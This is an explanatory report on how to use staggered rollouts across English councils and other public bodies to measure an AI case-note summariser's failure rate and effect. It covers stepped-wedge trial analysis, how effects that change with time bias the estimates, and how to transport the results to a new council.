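# Testing deployed AI systems through staggered rollouts across many public bodies

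## What a rollout across many public bodies can be asked to show

A staggered rollout introduces one system at many organisations on different dates. Between the first date and the last, some organisations have the system and others are still waiting for it, so researchers can compare the two groups. Hospitals, councils, courts and benefit offices now adopt artificial intelligence (AI) systems in this way, often just because a supplier can train only so many staff at once. With some planning, the rollout can also serve as an experiment. Most such experiments with AI come from health care, so a conclusion about a housing office or a court often relies on evidence from hospitals.

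Suppose a government gives one AI system to 20 councils over a year. The system turns a recorded interview between a housing officer and a resident into a draft case note, which the officer corrects and files. Four councils start immediately and four more follow every ten weeks, so the last four wait about nine months. Something similar is under way in England. In *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (2026), the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) described a tool that transcribes conversations and drafts case notes from them. The ministry hoped to reach about 1,000 users in at least 12 councils by the end of the financial year, and later to open the tool to every English council that wants it for housing work. The UK government's *Innovation and prototyping* reports that the 2025 trial of the tool's predecessor, Minute, had 400 users in 22 local authorities.

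A minister who paid for the 20-council rollout would want to know how often the system gets a case wrong, what difference it makes to the service, and whether either answer will hold in a 21st council. These questions need different data, and a rollout can answer one without answering the other two. People tend to combine all three into "does it work?"

### How often the system errs, and what it changes

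The failure rate is the share of cases in which the AI system's own output is wrong or harmful by a stated standard. For the summariser, the standard might be that a draft fails if it contains something nobody said or omits something relevant to the resident's right to housing. People who know the work can measure this rate by checking a sample of drafts against the recordings, and they don't need a council without the system for comparison.

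The effect of an AI system is the difference between an outcome with the system and what it would have been in the same service without it. The outcome could be the minutes an officer spends on notes, the share of filed notes that contain a mistake, or the weeks a family waits for a decision. Evaluators can measure the first and last of these without marking any AI drafts. The hard part is working out what would have happened without the system.

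*Building better frontline services* describes two projects by the Incubator for AI (i.AI), a UK government team that builds tools for public services. One measured how often a system fails, and the other measured the effects of using one. In the Medguard project, the team ran an AI system over real primary care records to look for dangerous prescriptions, and experts reviewed 277 cases. The system caught every known prescribing issue, raised false alarms in 17% of patients, and found all the relevant issues with the right remedy in only 46.9% of cases. These figures are failure rates, or can be used to calculate them, but they don't show whether patients would fare better if pharmacists used the system. For Caddy, an assistant for advisers at the charity Citizens Advice, the team reports a randomised trial in which the tool halved response times and doubled advisers' confidence in their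 answers. These effects don't show how often Caddy's answers fail, because an adviser can be quick and confident but still wrong.

The two measures can even point in opposite directions. In an invented example, the summariser gets something material wrong in 8 out of 100 drafts at every council. Before it arrived, 6 out of 100 notes that officers wrote themselves contained such a mistake. At one council, officers read each draft closely and catch half the errors, so 4 bad notes in 100 reach the file, fewer than before. At another, overworked officers catch only one error in eight, so 7 in 100 reach the file and the service has got worse, even though the summariser's failure rate is the same at both councils.

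The share of errors that staff catch links the two measures, and evaluators can measure it too. HM Treasury's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* gives a similar example, also hypothetical. Civil servants with a document-summarising tool spend 3 hours 15 minutes on a briefing note, against 4 hours 55 minutes for those without it, and an expert panel gives the two sets of notes nearly equal marks. This comparison measures the tool's effect. Separately, the evaluators check a random selection of the tool's outputs for invented facts and see whether any remained in the finished briefings. Evaluators would need to take both measurements in the 20 councils. MHCLG intends officers to review all AI-generated text before it enters a case record, so the tool's effect on the records will depend largely on how well officers review it.

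Every council has a "before" value for the time its officers spend on notes, but none has one for the AI system's failure rate, because a system that has not arrived has produced no drafts to mark. Officers' own notes also contained errors, but those belong to the old service and are needed only to estimate the system's effect. That estimate is hard to make fairly, because, as *i.AI's approach to evaluation* (2025) points out, no tool can beat human work if human work is the gold standard. A fair comparison would mark the officer's note and the AI's draft against the same recording.

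One way to get an early failure rate is silent running, which means running the system and recording its outputs without showing them to staff. In the weeks before its start date, a council would let the summariser process interviews, hide the drafts, and have officers write their notes as usual. Assessors would then mark the hidden drafts. This measures the failure rate before officers change their habits. Once the tool is live, they may adjust how they speak to suit the microphone, or use the tool only for easy interviews, and either would change the failure rate even if the software stayed the same. Filed notes also become a worse reference after the start date, because an assessor who checks the AI's draft against a note that began as that draft is partly comparing the system's output with itself.

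Silent running means recording residents for a tool that does nothing for their cases, so the council needs a legal basis and has to explain the recording. It also can't measure the tool's effect, because officers never see the drafts. In one of HM Treasury's worked examples, a department shows grant officers the results of an AI fraud check for only some applications. If the system also checks the rest and the department stores those results without showing them to officers, it has both silent running and a comparison group.

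That fraud example also shows how easily two measures can be confused. Officers with the AI reject 10% of about 20,000 applications, officers without it reject 5% of a similar number, and the rates of appeal and of successful appeal are the same in both groups. With equal rates, twice as many rejections means twice as many applicants wrongly refused. If appeals overturned 4% of rejections in each group, for example, 80 applicants would have been wrongly refused with the AI and 40 without it. HM Treasury takes the equal rates as a sign that the extra rejections did not harm legitimate applicants, but they show only that the share of rejections that are wrong is unchanged. The evaluators set out to monitor the share of applicants wrongly refused, which has doubled.

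### Why public bodies suit the method, and where they differ

In such a rollout, each site switches to the AI system as a unit. A site, which statisticians call a cluster, is one public body or one branch of it. Public bodies make unusually good sites because they often do similar work. English housing authorities, for example, owe the same statutory duties to people who become homeless, so officers in different towns ask broadly the same questions and make the same kinds of decisions. Competing firms would rarely have that much in common.

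Public bodies also keep records that researchers can compare. The *Magenta Book* (2026), HM Treasury's central guidance on evaluation, recommends common measures across the projects in a programme, preferably from administrative systems. It cites the evaluation of the Troubled Families Programme, in which the Office for National Statistics linked families' details from councils to police, school, tax and benefit records. The agreements for this linking took two years to negotiate, twice as long as the whole 20-council rollout, so common records help most when someone has secured access early.

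A central department that supplies software can also decide when each site's logins start to work. According to i.AI, more than 40 local Citizens Advice offices use Caddy and over 70 more are on the waiting list. If the charity drew lots for the order of that list, it would have the beginnings of a trial. Giving everyone at a site the same start date also makes it harder for people in control groups to use the tool under test, which i.AI's evaluation team has seen them do by borrowing colleagues' laptops. The team suggests randomising by team instead of by person. Randomising by council would separate the groups further.

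The sites still differ from one another. MHCLG's first partners include Birmingham, with over a million residents, and Hart, a Hampshire district with about a tenth as many. The ministry is looking for more councils that differ in size, geography and regional dialect, and dialect matters a good deal for transcription software. Sites also differ in case mix, the proportions of different kinds of people and cases the system handles. In the Local Government Association's *Kingston Council* case study, an AI note-taker used in adult social care cut note-taking for supervisions by around 75%, but the council's evaluation found limitations for service users with low verbal skills or mental capacity. A council with more such residents could see more failures from the same software.

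Staff differ too. Eichler (2026), in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work*, reported on interviews that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, held with 39 social workers across 17 councils. The social workers' views varied widely on how accurate the tools were and who was responsible for oversight. These are perceptions, not measured error rates, but if councils disagree about who checks the drafts, staff probably catch a larger share of errors in some councils than in others.

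Finally, sites with nominally the same system may run different configurations. A configuration is the model version, prompt, alert threshold and software integration in use at a site on a given date. One council may connect the summariser to its case-management software while another has officers paste text across by hand. If the supplier replaces the underlying model halfway through the year, councils that joined in the spring and those that joined in the autumn will have tried different products.

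These differences can threaten an estimate's internal validity, meaning whether it is right for the sites and period under study, or its external validity, meaning whether it also holds elsewhere or when the programme grows. Drawing lots for start dates protects internal validity but does little for external validity, because the lottery covers only the councils that volunteered. Those councils may be better run than others, or more desperate. MHCLG's partner councils are also helping to design the tool, so it will probably suit their work better than other councils' work. According to HM Treasury, evaluators can support external validity by testing in many contexts, or by learning enough about how a programme worked to infer whether it would work elsewhere. A transport formula, an equation that predicts a result in a new population from results in studied ones, makes the assumptions behind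 such an inference explicit.

### What the UK guidance advises

HM Treasury last updated its guidance on evaluating AI interventions in July 2025, and the 2026 Magenta Book still refers readers to it. The guidance's central argument is that digital delivery gives evaluators more control than they would have over, for example, a new building. They can randomise, by individual or by site, who gets access, who gets encouragement or training, or when access begins. HM Treasury says random timing may fit best where a gradual rollout is already planned. If randomisation isn't possible, a staggered rollout still allows difference-in-differences, which compares the change at sites that adopted the system with the change over the same period at sites that had not. This requires measurements from before the start dates, and the guidance warns that a fast launch can leave no time to collect them.

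In a section on differing impacts, HM Treasury says that AI systems may work unevenly across groups because of gaps in their training data, or because some people find them hard to use, and it wants samples large enough to detect this. Small groups can be hard to assess from a random sample. If one interview in 20 goes through an interpreter, a random sample of 200 drafts contains about ten from such interviews, and a single bad draft moves that group's failure rate by ten percentage points. The guidance recommends over-sampling small groups and correcting for this when estimating the overall result. On whether findings will apply in other settings, HM Treasury mostly asks evaluators to explain the limits and to specify which model the service used and how.

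HM Treasury's *Summary of Magenta Book Updates* (2026) lists artificial intelligence among six areas of substantive change in the May 2026 revision of the Magenta Book, but the new material concerns evaluators who use AI in their own work, for instance to code interviews. Its warning that suppliers update models "often without notice" applies equally to a council's summariser. The revision also adds a section on place-based programmes that is relevant to the 20 councils, with a reminder that governments do not pick places at random, which can make it hard to find matching areas for comparison.

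HM Treasury's annex on small-scale testing, *Test and Learn* (2026), recommends planning a phased or randomised rollout early, because a universal launch leaves no sites to serve as a comparison. In one of its case studies, 27 parents in Sheffield signed up for a literacy programme after a trial of new outreach methods, against two in a comparison area. The areas had not been matched, which makes the comparison weak, and *Test and Learn* rightly treats the result only as early promise. It recommends that, after a full evaluation, government scale up programmes that succeed across contexts and adapt those whose benefits depend on local conditions. How much results can vary between sites and still count as success across contexts is a statistical question. One way to answer it is to use a prediction interval, the range in which analysts expect the true result at a new, comparable site to fall.

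In its Test and Learn annex, HM Treasury advises teams to delay formal impact evaluation until the design is stable and no major changes are due. In its AI guidance, it expects systems to keep changing after full rollout and recommends repeated evaluation. Both are reasonable, but they are hard to reconcile for AI. A department may wait indefinitely for a stable design, but if it freezes the configuration for a year, it may end up with a sound estimate for a version it no longer wants. i.AI suggests evaluating a "frozen snapshot" of the tool and merging it with the live version later. For a year-long rollout, the least bad option is probably to freeze as much as the supplier allows and log every change by site and date, so that analysts can at least try to allow for the changes.

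The Magenta Book's randomised designs include the stepped wedge, in which every site starts without the system and switches to it on a randomly assigned date. HM Treasury says phased starts in general can work if outcomes in the first group appear before the next group joins. Ten weeks is long enough to see a change in the time officers spend on notes. But if the outcome is whether a family still has a home a year later, all 20 councils will have the system before the first results come in.

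## What a stepped-wedge rollout can establish

The plan for the 20 councils needs ten extra weeks at the beginning, with every council working as usual, to count as a stepped-wedge design. In the original plan, four councils start on day one, which leaves evaluators no time to measure how those four worked without the system. With the change, the rollout has six periods of ten weeks. Four councils, chosen by lottery, start using the system at the beginning of each period after the first. In the table, 0 means that a group of councils does not have the system yet. The other numbers are exposure times, so 3 means that the group is in its third period of use.

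| Councils | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 | Period 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (four councils) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Group 2 (four councils) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Group 3 (four councils) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Group 4 (four councils) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Group 5 (four councils) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Evaluators can read this table in two directions, which Hargreaves, Copas and colleagues (2015) call vertical and horizontal in *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial*. A vertical comparison is between councils with the system and councils still waiting in the same ten weeks. Because a lottery decided who was waiting, the two groups otherwise differ only by chance. A horizontal comparison is between the same council's results before and after it switched. This removes differences between councils,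 but it mixes the system's effect with everything else that changed over that time.

The layout is also convenient for measuring failure rates. If the waiting councils run the summariser silently, assessors can mark drafts from all 20 councils in all six periods.

### The standard model and its assumptions

Analysts usually combine the vertical and horizontal comparisons in one equation:

outcome = site level + period level + effect × switch + error

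The switch equals 1 when a site has the system and 0 when it does not. In symbols, for case *k* at site *i* in period *j*:

$$Y_{ijk} = \alpha_i + \beta_j + \delta X_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ijk}$$

The site level (α) removes lasting differences between sites. If officers in Birmingham have always taken longer over their notes than officers in Hart, that gap goes into the two councils' site levels and does not count for or against the system. The period level (β) removes changes that affect every site at once, such as a winter rise in homelessness or a new statutory form. The error (ε) is the remaining variation between individual cases, and it determines how uncertain the estimate is. The last term, δ, is the system's effect, expressed as a single number. Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials*, call this an "immediate treatment" model because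 it assumes that the whole effect appears in the first period of use and stays the same afterwards.

Several assumptions have to hold before δ means what it appears to mean.

The order in which councils start using the system must be random. If the keenest councils go first, they may already be improving faster than the rest, and evaluators will mistake that difference for an effect of the system. Even a random order can produce unbalanced groups when there are only 20 councils, so evaluators often choose at random from only those orders that spread large and small sites evenly.

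The design assumes no anticipation, meaning that sites do not change what they do in advance of their start date. If a council knows the summariser will arrive in March and stops replacing typists who leave, it breaks this assumption. Its notes get worse before the switch, which makes the system look better than it is.

There must also be no spillover between sites. Officers who change jobs, or councils that share a housing team, can carry the tool, or habits learned from it, to sites that are still supposed to be waiting for it. Spillover is harder to prevent when individuals are randomised instead of whole sites. *Optimizing precision in stepped-wedge designs via machine learning and quadratic inference functions* (Lyu and Wang, 2026) reanalyses a rollout in which the Chicago Police Department randomly assigned each of 5,537 officers to one of 72 months for training in procedural justice.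 Police officers work alongside each other, so a trained officer could well influence an untrained one. Training whole stations at once would have made that less likely, but it would have left far fewer units to randomise.

The equation also gives all sites the same period level. Hemming and Taljaard (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, warn that this is a poor assumption for trials with a few sites in each of several countries. English councils share laws and budget cycles, which makes the assumption more plausible, but homelessness can rise quickly in one region and hardly at all in another.

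Finally, the effect must be constant over exposure time, meaning it is as large in a site's first ten-week period with the system as in its fifth. If it isn't, the estimate can be much more misleading than an average of the early and late effects.

### How a harmful system can look helpful

In a hypothetical rollout with two sites and three periods, site A starts using the system in period 2 and site B in period 3. Without the system, each site would record 20 errors per 1,000 cases, and nothing else changes over time. The system adds 2 errors per 1,000 cases in a site's first period of use and 8 in its second.

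| Errors per 1,000 cases | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 20 | 22 | 28 |
| Site B | 20 | 20 | 22 |
| A minus B | 0 | 2 | 6 |

The system does harm in every period in which it is used. The standard model has a separate fixed level for each site and assumes that the system's effect is always the same size. Neither site has the system in period 1 and both have it in period 3, so under the model any gap between the sites in those periods must come from their fixed levels. The gap is 0 in period 1 and 6 in period 3, so the best estimate of the lasting difference is the average, 3. In period 2, when only site A has the system, site A should therefore have 3 more errors than site B even if the system did nothing. It has only 2 more, so the model estimates that the system reduces errors by one per 1,000 cases.

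The same number, −1, is the average of two difference-in-differences comparisons. When A starts using the system, its errors rise by 2 while B's stay level, which gives +2. That comparison is sound. When B starts, its errors also rise by 2, but A's rise by 6 over the same period, which gives −4. This second comparison uses A's second period of use as the control, when the system is still increasing A's errors, so the system wrongly appears to reduce B's.

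The estimate for this layout is 1.5 times the effect in the first period of use minus 0.5 times the effect in the second, which here gives 1.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 8 = −1. Adding sites would make this wrong answer look more certain without correcting it. *Adequacy radii for stepped-wedge trials with time-varying effects* (Halkiewicz and Alexeev, 2026) proves that with three periods and fixed site levels, these weights stay the same however many sites start on each date.

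The reversal is weaker if analysts treat the site levels as random draws from a common distribution, because the estimate then relies more on vertical comparisons. This effect shrinks as the number of cases grows. Suppose that in this example lasting differences between sites account for 5% of the variation between cases. The formula of Kenny and colleagues then gives an estimate of about +0.5 extra errors with ten cases per site and period, and about −0.5 with 50. The true average over the two exposure times is 5. Large public bodies produce hundreds of cases in ten weeks, which pushes the estimate back towards −1.

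Longer rollouts have the same problem. For the 20 councils, Halkiewicz and Alexeev's formula for fixed site levels gives these weights:

| Exposure time (periods) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the standard estimate | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.04 | −0.13 | −0.14 |

The weights add up to 1, so the model gives the right answer when the effect is constant. But the estimate depends almost entirely on the first 20 weeks of use, and a larger effect after 30 weeks lowers it because those weeks have negative weights. If the effect grows in a straight line, the standard estimate equals the value of that line half a period after the start, however long the trial lasts.

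### Estimating the effect by exposure time

The obvious remedy is to stop assuming a constant effect. Kenny and colleagues replace the single δ with a separate effect for each exposure time, and average those effects or report whichever one matters most. In the two-site example, this recovers both effects exactly. Period 2 shows that the first-period effect is 2. In period 3, A has 6 more errors than B, and B's errors include a first-period effect of 2, so A's second-period effect must be 8 and the average of the two effects is 5.

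The 8 was not measured directly, because by period 3 no site was without the system. The calculation relies on the assumption that B's first ten weeks went exactly as A's had. In any complete wedge, estimates for the longest exposure times rely on a chain of such assumptions, and few sites reach those times. All 20 councils have a first period of use, but only four reach a fifth.

Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2026), in *Factors affecting power in stepped wedge trials when the treatment effect varies with time*, calculated that a trial commonly needs 1.5 to 3 times the sample to keep 90% power when it estimates an average effect over all exposure times instead of using the standard model. In one design with eight start dates, detecting an effect in the first period of use required 6 people per site in each period, and detecting an effect of the same size in the sixth required 36. Some designs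 needed more sites because no number of extra people per site was enough. Extra measurement before the first site starts can increase power considerably, but extra measurement after the last site has started adds little.

The standard model assumes a constant effect, and Halkiewicz and Alexeev worked out how much the effect can vary before the model's confidence intervals become unreliable. Their tolerance, the "adequacy radius", is the largest typical departure of the exposure-time effects from their average at which a 95% confidence interval still contains the true average at least 90% of the time. They express it as a fraction of the effect that the trial was planned to detect. For a complete wedge, it is only about 12% to 16% at realistic levels of similarity within sites.

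For the 20 councils with fixed site levels it is 12%. If the trial has 80% power to detect a saving of ten minutes per note, and the real saving grows steadily from eight minutes in the first period of use to twelve in the fifth, that modest change is a typical departure of 14%. The standard model's estimate would average 7.5 minutes instead of 10, and the interval would contain the true average about 89% of the time.

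Testing for a changing effect and reverting to the standard model if the test finds none is a weak safeguard. Halkiewicz and Alexeev reanalysed a trial of digital support for tuberculosis patients in 18 Ugandan health facilities and found no sign that the effect changed. But if the effect had varied by three times the tolerance, the confidence interval would have contained the true effect only half the time, and the test would have detected the variation in just 37% of such trials.

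Another of their reanalyses shows how large the discrepancy can be. Two Melbourne hospitals withdrew weekend physiotherapy and similar services from 12 wards in random order. The standard model estimates that stays became about 12% longer, while the average over exposure times is about 26%. However, a model in which the effect varies with calendar time instead fits the data about as well, and under that model 12% is roughly right. A complete wedge with 12 wards could not establish whether the effect varied with exposure time or calendar time.

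Leaving a few wards waiting until the study was over would have helped most. In a model based on the Melbourne data, holding back two of the 12 wards cut the variance of the exposure-time estimate by 30%, without any more wards switching in the same month. In a planning example with 24 sites, the exposure-time analysis of a complete wedge had 2.27 times the variance of the standard analysis, and holding back four sites reduced this to 1.52 times. The waiting sites can still have the system afterwards.

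### Why constancy is doubtful for AI

The effect of an AI assistant may change over time, because it depends on how people use the output, and people change with practice. A surgical checklist, by contrast, probably has much the same effect in its first month as in its tenth. In the earlier invented example, councils filed 6 bad notes per 100 before they had the summariser. Afterwards, a council whose officers checked the drafts closely filed 4, and one whose officers checked less closely filed 7. A single council could go from 4 to 7 within a year as its officers grow less careful. The summariser would then prevent 2 bad notes per 100 at first and add 1 per 100 by the end, even though its own failure rate had not changed.

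If that slide were steady over the five periods of use, the true average effect would be a reduction of 0.5 bad notes per 100. The standard model would estimate a reduction of about 2.4, which is larger than the system ever achieved. The minister would get this estimate while the earliest councils were filing worse notes than before.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, describe several ways staff may change as they use a system. They may come to rely on it and agree with whatever it recommends. They may tire of false alarms and ignore it even when it is right, a problem known in hospitals as alert fatigue. Or they may learn when to trust it, in which case the effect improves. Experiments cited in the paper suggest that early mistakes by an algorithm can make people sceptical of it for a long time. Wang and Baiocchi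 also raise the possibility that staff lose the skill to do the work unaided, though they describe the evidence for this as "nascent". None of this establishes how the effect of a particular tool will change in a particular office, but it is a reason to check for change rather than assume there is none.

Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them medical, and found that only 51 dealt with repeated exposure in any way.

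One proposal is for trials to estimate four effects. In an invented example, staff who have never had the AI get 80 out of 100 decisions right in a given week, staff using it for the first time get 86, staff who have had it all along get 83, and staff who had it until last week get 76.

| Effect | Comparison in the same week | Correct decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Assisted all along, against never assisted | 83 − 80 = +3 |
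| Immediate | Assisted for the first time, against never assisted | 86 − 80 = +6 |
| Habituation | Assisted all along, against assisted for the first time | 83 − 86 = −3 |
| Skilling | Assisted until now and then not, against never assisted | 76 − 80 = −4 |

The global effect is always the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A minister needs it to decide whether to keep the system everywhere, but it does not show that half the initial benefit has gone. A department that knows the habituation effect might try refresher training, or show the AI's advice only in cases where people tend to need it. It would have to interview staff first, because growing over-reliance and growing indifference can produce the same habituation effect of −3. The skilling effect matters during an outage, or when a contract ends and the service has to manage without the supplier.

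An ordinary stepped-wedge rollout can't measure the skilling effect, because no site ever stops using the AI. Wang and Baiocchi's "stepped double wedge" therefore staggers stops as well as starts. Some staff have the AI throughout, some never have it, some gain it partway through, and others start with it and lose it partway through. The dates of these changes are chosen at random. Each period then includes people in all four of the situations in the table.

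This leaves very few participants on each schedule. A trial with five periods has ten schedules, so 20 councils would provide only two for each. As the trial goes on, more participants have started late or stopped early and no longer help to estimate the global effect. A simple trial, in which each participant has the AI either throughout or not at all, uses all its participants for that estimate, and Wang and Baiocchi suggest considering it when participants are few. Councils might also object to giving up a useful tool because of a lottery.

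Wang and Baiocchi also examine a cheaper alternative, deciding at random, case by case, whether an officer sees the AI's advice. HM Treasury's fraud example, in which officers see the AI's result for only some applications, uses this design. Because the same officer handles both kinds of case, habits formed on the assisted cases carry over to the others, and no officer uses the system for every case. Suppose officers see the advice in half their cases, the AI is right 90% of the time, and constant use would make them 20 percentage points more likely to agree with it. By Wang and Baiocchi's formula, a long trial of this kind would understate the gain in correct decisions by 8 percentage points.

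A biased estimate can have a smaller overall error than an unbiased one that is very noisy. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing reliance, the double wedge needed more than about 175 decision-makers to have the smaller overall error when past use had a strong influence, and more than about 3,700 when the influence was weak. These simulations randomised individuals. If whole councils switched together, there would be far fewer units, a case Wang and Baiocchi leave to future work.

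Wang and Baiocchi's framework covers discrete decisions and an algorithm that stays fixed during the trial. A summariser built on a large language model writes free text, and its supplier may change it at any time. They expect the same ideas to apply to such a system, but their formulas do not carry over directly.

### When the supplier changes the model

*Analysis of Stepped‐Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials When Treatment Effects Vary* (Lee, Turner and Kenny, 2025) emphasises that exposure time and calendar time differ in a staggered rollout. Staff habits change with how long a public body has used the system, while an update that a supplier sends to every user on the same day reaches all bodies using the system at once, however long they have had it.

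Suppose that in period 4 the councils using the summariser file 50 bad notes per 1,000 and the waiting councils file 60. The supplier replaces the underlying model at the start of period 5. In that period the councils using the summariser again file 50, while the waiting councils file 66, perhaps because winter has brought more complicated cases. The system's advantage has grown from 10 to 16 bad notes per 1,000, a change that can't be detected from the users' rate alone.

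Some of the extra 6 may come from practice, because the users have also had ten more weeks with the tool. Evaluators can allow for this by looking only at each group's first ten weeks. Group 3 spends them with the old model and group 4 with the new one, and in both periods some councils are still waiting for the tool and can serve as a comparison.

If the update arrives in period 6 instead, this is no longer possible. All 20 councils then have the system and receive the new model together, so an update that adds 6 errors per 1,000 can't be distinguished from a bad winter that adds 6. Either would raise the period level by the same amount. Lyu and Wang state the general result that, when effects may vary with the calendar, the data do not determine the effect in the last period of a wedge unless some site is still without the system. An evaluator who expects updates late in the rollout therefore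 has another reason to hold a few sites back.

If the supplier can run two versions at once, a lottery could also decide when each site gets the new version, which would make the update a second intervention. *A Framework for Parametric Time-Varying Treatment Effects* (Levy and Yamal, 2026) provides power calculations for rollouts with two interventions. It found that effects which build up gradually can multiply the number of sites required, so 20 councils might well be too few.

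The failure rate is much easier to track when the model is updated. Assessors can run the old and new models on the same recordings and mark both sets of drafts, without needing any councils that are still waiting for the system. They cannot learn from this comparison whether officers will catch the new model's mistakes as often as they caught the old one's.

### Compared with a parallel trial

The main alternative is a parallel cluster trial. Half the sites, chosen at random, get the system on the same date, and the other half go without it until the study ends. Hemming and Taljaard argue that researchers should usually prefer this design when it is feasible.

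Their main reason is the risk of bias. In a stepped-wedge trial, most observations without the system come from early in the study and most observations with it come from late, so the system's effect is mixed up with calendar time, and only the statistical model can separate them. A parallel trial avoids this by measuring both groups over the same months. *Cluster‐Randomized Trials in Emergency Care Research* even suggests that a stepped-wedge trial is better described as a before-and-after study with a random order of rollout. That description understates the value of the vertical comparisons, which are properly randomised, but it is a fair warning about an analysis that relies on the horizontal ones.

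A stepped wedge also creates more opportunity for the periods with and without the system to overlap, because every site has to change over during the study. Some sites will start using the system early or keep their old routine after the switch. Hemming and Taljaard recommend a transition period that counts towards neither condition. They also warn about choosing cases when staff know whether the site has switched. An officer who records only easy interviews will make the summariser look good, so evaluators should measure every interview, including those where nobody used the tool.

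Because a stepped-wedge trial compares each site with itself, it can need far fewer sites than a parallel trial when sites are large and very different from each other, as councils tend to be. With few sites, a parallel trial may be unable to reach 80% power at all. But the usual power calculations assume that the effect stays constant over exposure time. When the wedge's analysis allows the effect to change, a parallel trial with a baseline period estimates the average effect over exposure time with about a third less variance than the wedge in Halkiewicz and Alexeev's example with 24 sites and five periods. In the Melbourne example, where wards differed a great deal, the two designs were nearly equal. The parallel trial also gives every exposure time the same weight, so even the standard model yields a proper average and the sign reversal can't occur.

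Hemming and Taljaard are not persuaded by the most common argument for a stepped wedge, which is that it is fair because every site eventually gets the system. If officials already know that the system helps, they have no good reason to make any site wait for a study. If they don't know, some sites can reasonably go without it during a parallel trial and receive it afterwards if it works. Hargreaves and colleagues allow an exception that matters for public bodies. If a shortage of trainers or money would force a phased rollout anyway, the study does not cause the delay. Drawing lots to decide the order then does no harm, and it is arguably fairer than serving the best-connected councils first.

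Limited training capacity does not rule out a parallel trial either, because evaluators can randomise in batches, with some sites in each batch starting and the others waiting. Hemming and Taljaard think this becomes impractical only when just a couple of sites can start at a time, whereas four of the 20 councils can start together.

If ministers insist that all 20 councils get the system on the original schedule, evaluators can still end the main comparison after period 5, just before the last four councils switch on. Those four then serve as controls throughout, as in the parallel design. By Halkiewicz and Alexeev's formula, this raises the tolerance for a changing effect from about 12% to about 17%, but the comparison then covers only the first 40 weeks of use.

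## Predicting results in a population that was not studied

A 21st council is considering joining the rollout and wants to know how often the summariser would fail there. It has no drafts to mark yet, but it knows what kinds of cases its officers handle, and assessors at the 20 studied councils know how often the system fails on each kind. A transport formula combines these two pieces of information.

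Suppose the assessors sort cases into complex and simple ones.

| Kind of case | Failure rate at the studied councils | Share of cases at the studied councils | Share of cases at the new council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | 6% | 20% | 60% |
| Simple | 1% | 80% | 40% |

The studied councils have an overall failure rate of 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.0%. The predicted rate for the new council is 0.6 × 6% + 0.4 × 1% = 4.0%. For each kind of case, the software has the same failure rate in both places, but the new council can expect twice the overall failure rate because a larger share of its cases are hard.

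In general, the predicted result is a sum over kinds of case. Each term is the result for that kind at the studied sites multiplied by the kind's share in the new population:

$$R^{*}=\sum_k r_k\,p^{*}_k$$

Here $r_k$ is the result for kind *k* at the studied sites, and $p^{*}_k$ is the share of kind *k* in the new population.

The same arithmetic works for effects. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine applying the results of a randomised trial in Los Angeles to New York, where people are older on average. They weight the effect in each Los Angeles age group by that group's share of New York's population. Demographers have used this method, called standardisation, for about a century. Pearl and Bareinboim worked out when it is legitimate.

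The closest result for failure rates is in Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*. They proved a version of the formula for a prediction model's average error, which uses marked cases from the studied population and only unmarked cases from the new one. The formula holds even if the model predicts poorly. It also covers failure rates, because a failure rate is an average of pass-or-fail marks.

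### The same prediction by weighting

Analysts can also reach 4.0% by weighting the marked drafts until they resemble the new council's cases. Complex cases make up 60% of the new council's work and 20% of the sample, so each complex draft gets a weight of 60/20 = 3 and each simple draft gets 40/80 = 0.5. Among 1,000 marked drafts, 12 of the 200 complex ones and 8 of the 800 simple ones fail. The weighted number of failures is 12 × 3 + 8 × 0.5 = 40, out of a weighted total of 1,000.

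With two kinds of case, this only restates the formula. Weighting becomes more useful when cases differ in many ways at once, such as in the resident's age, the length of the interview and the type of housing problem. Steingrimsson and colleagues fit a model that estimates, from a case's characteristics, how likely it is to have come from the new population. They then weight each marked case by the odds that it did.

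Weighting makes the estimate less precise. Statisticians often describe this loss with an effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is 1,000² / (200 × 3² + 800 × 0.5²) = 500, so the 1,000 marked drafts carry about as much information as 500 drafts from the new council would. This figure is a little too high, because most failures occur among the 200 complex drafts, which have the larger weights. A direct calculation gives a 95% margin of error of about two percentage points either side of 4.0%, which is what roughly 370 drafts from the new council would give.

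The loss grows quickly as the populations become less alike. If only 20 of the 1,000 drafts had been complex, each of those 20 would have needed a weight of 30, and the effective sample size would have been about 55. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, address this by averaging predictions that apply the weights to different degrees. A half-weighted estimate for the new council might be about 3%. It would vary less from sample to sample than a fully weighted one but would be too low on average.

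Assessors who know in advance which councils will join later can avoid much of the loss of precision by choosing which drafts to mark. If they mark 600 complex and 400 simple drafts at the studied councils, the margin of error for the new council falls to about 1.2 points. They must then account for how they chose the drafts, because the raw failure rate in that sample is 4%, twice the true rate at the councils it came from. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) warns more generally that an audit of hard cases can reveal failures but can't estimate performance in a target population without weights and a justified account of the sampling.

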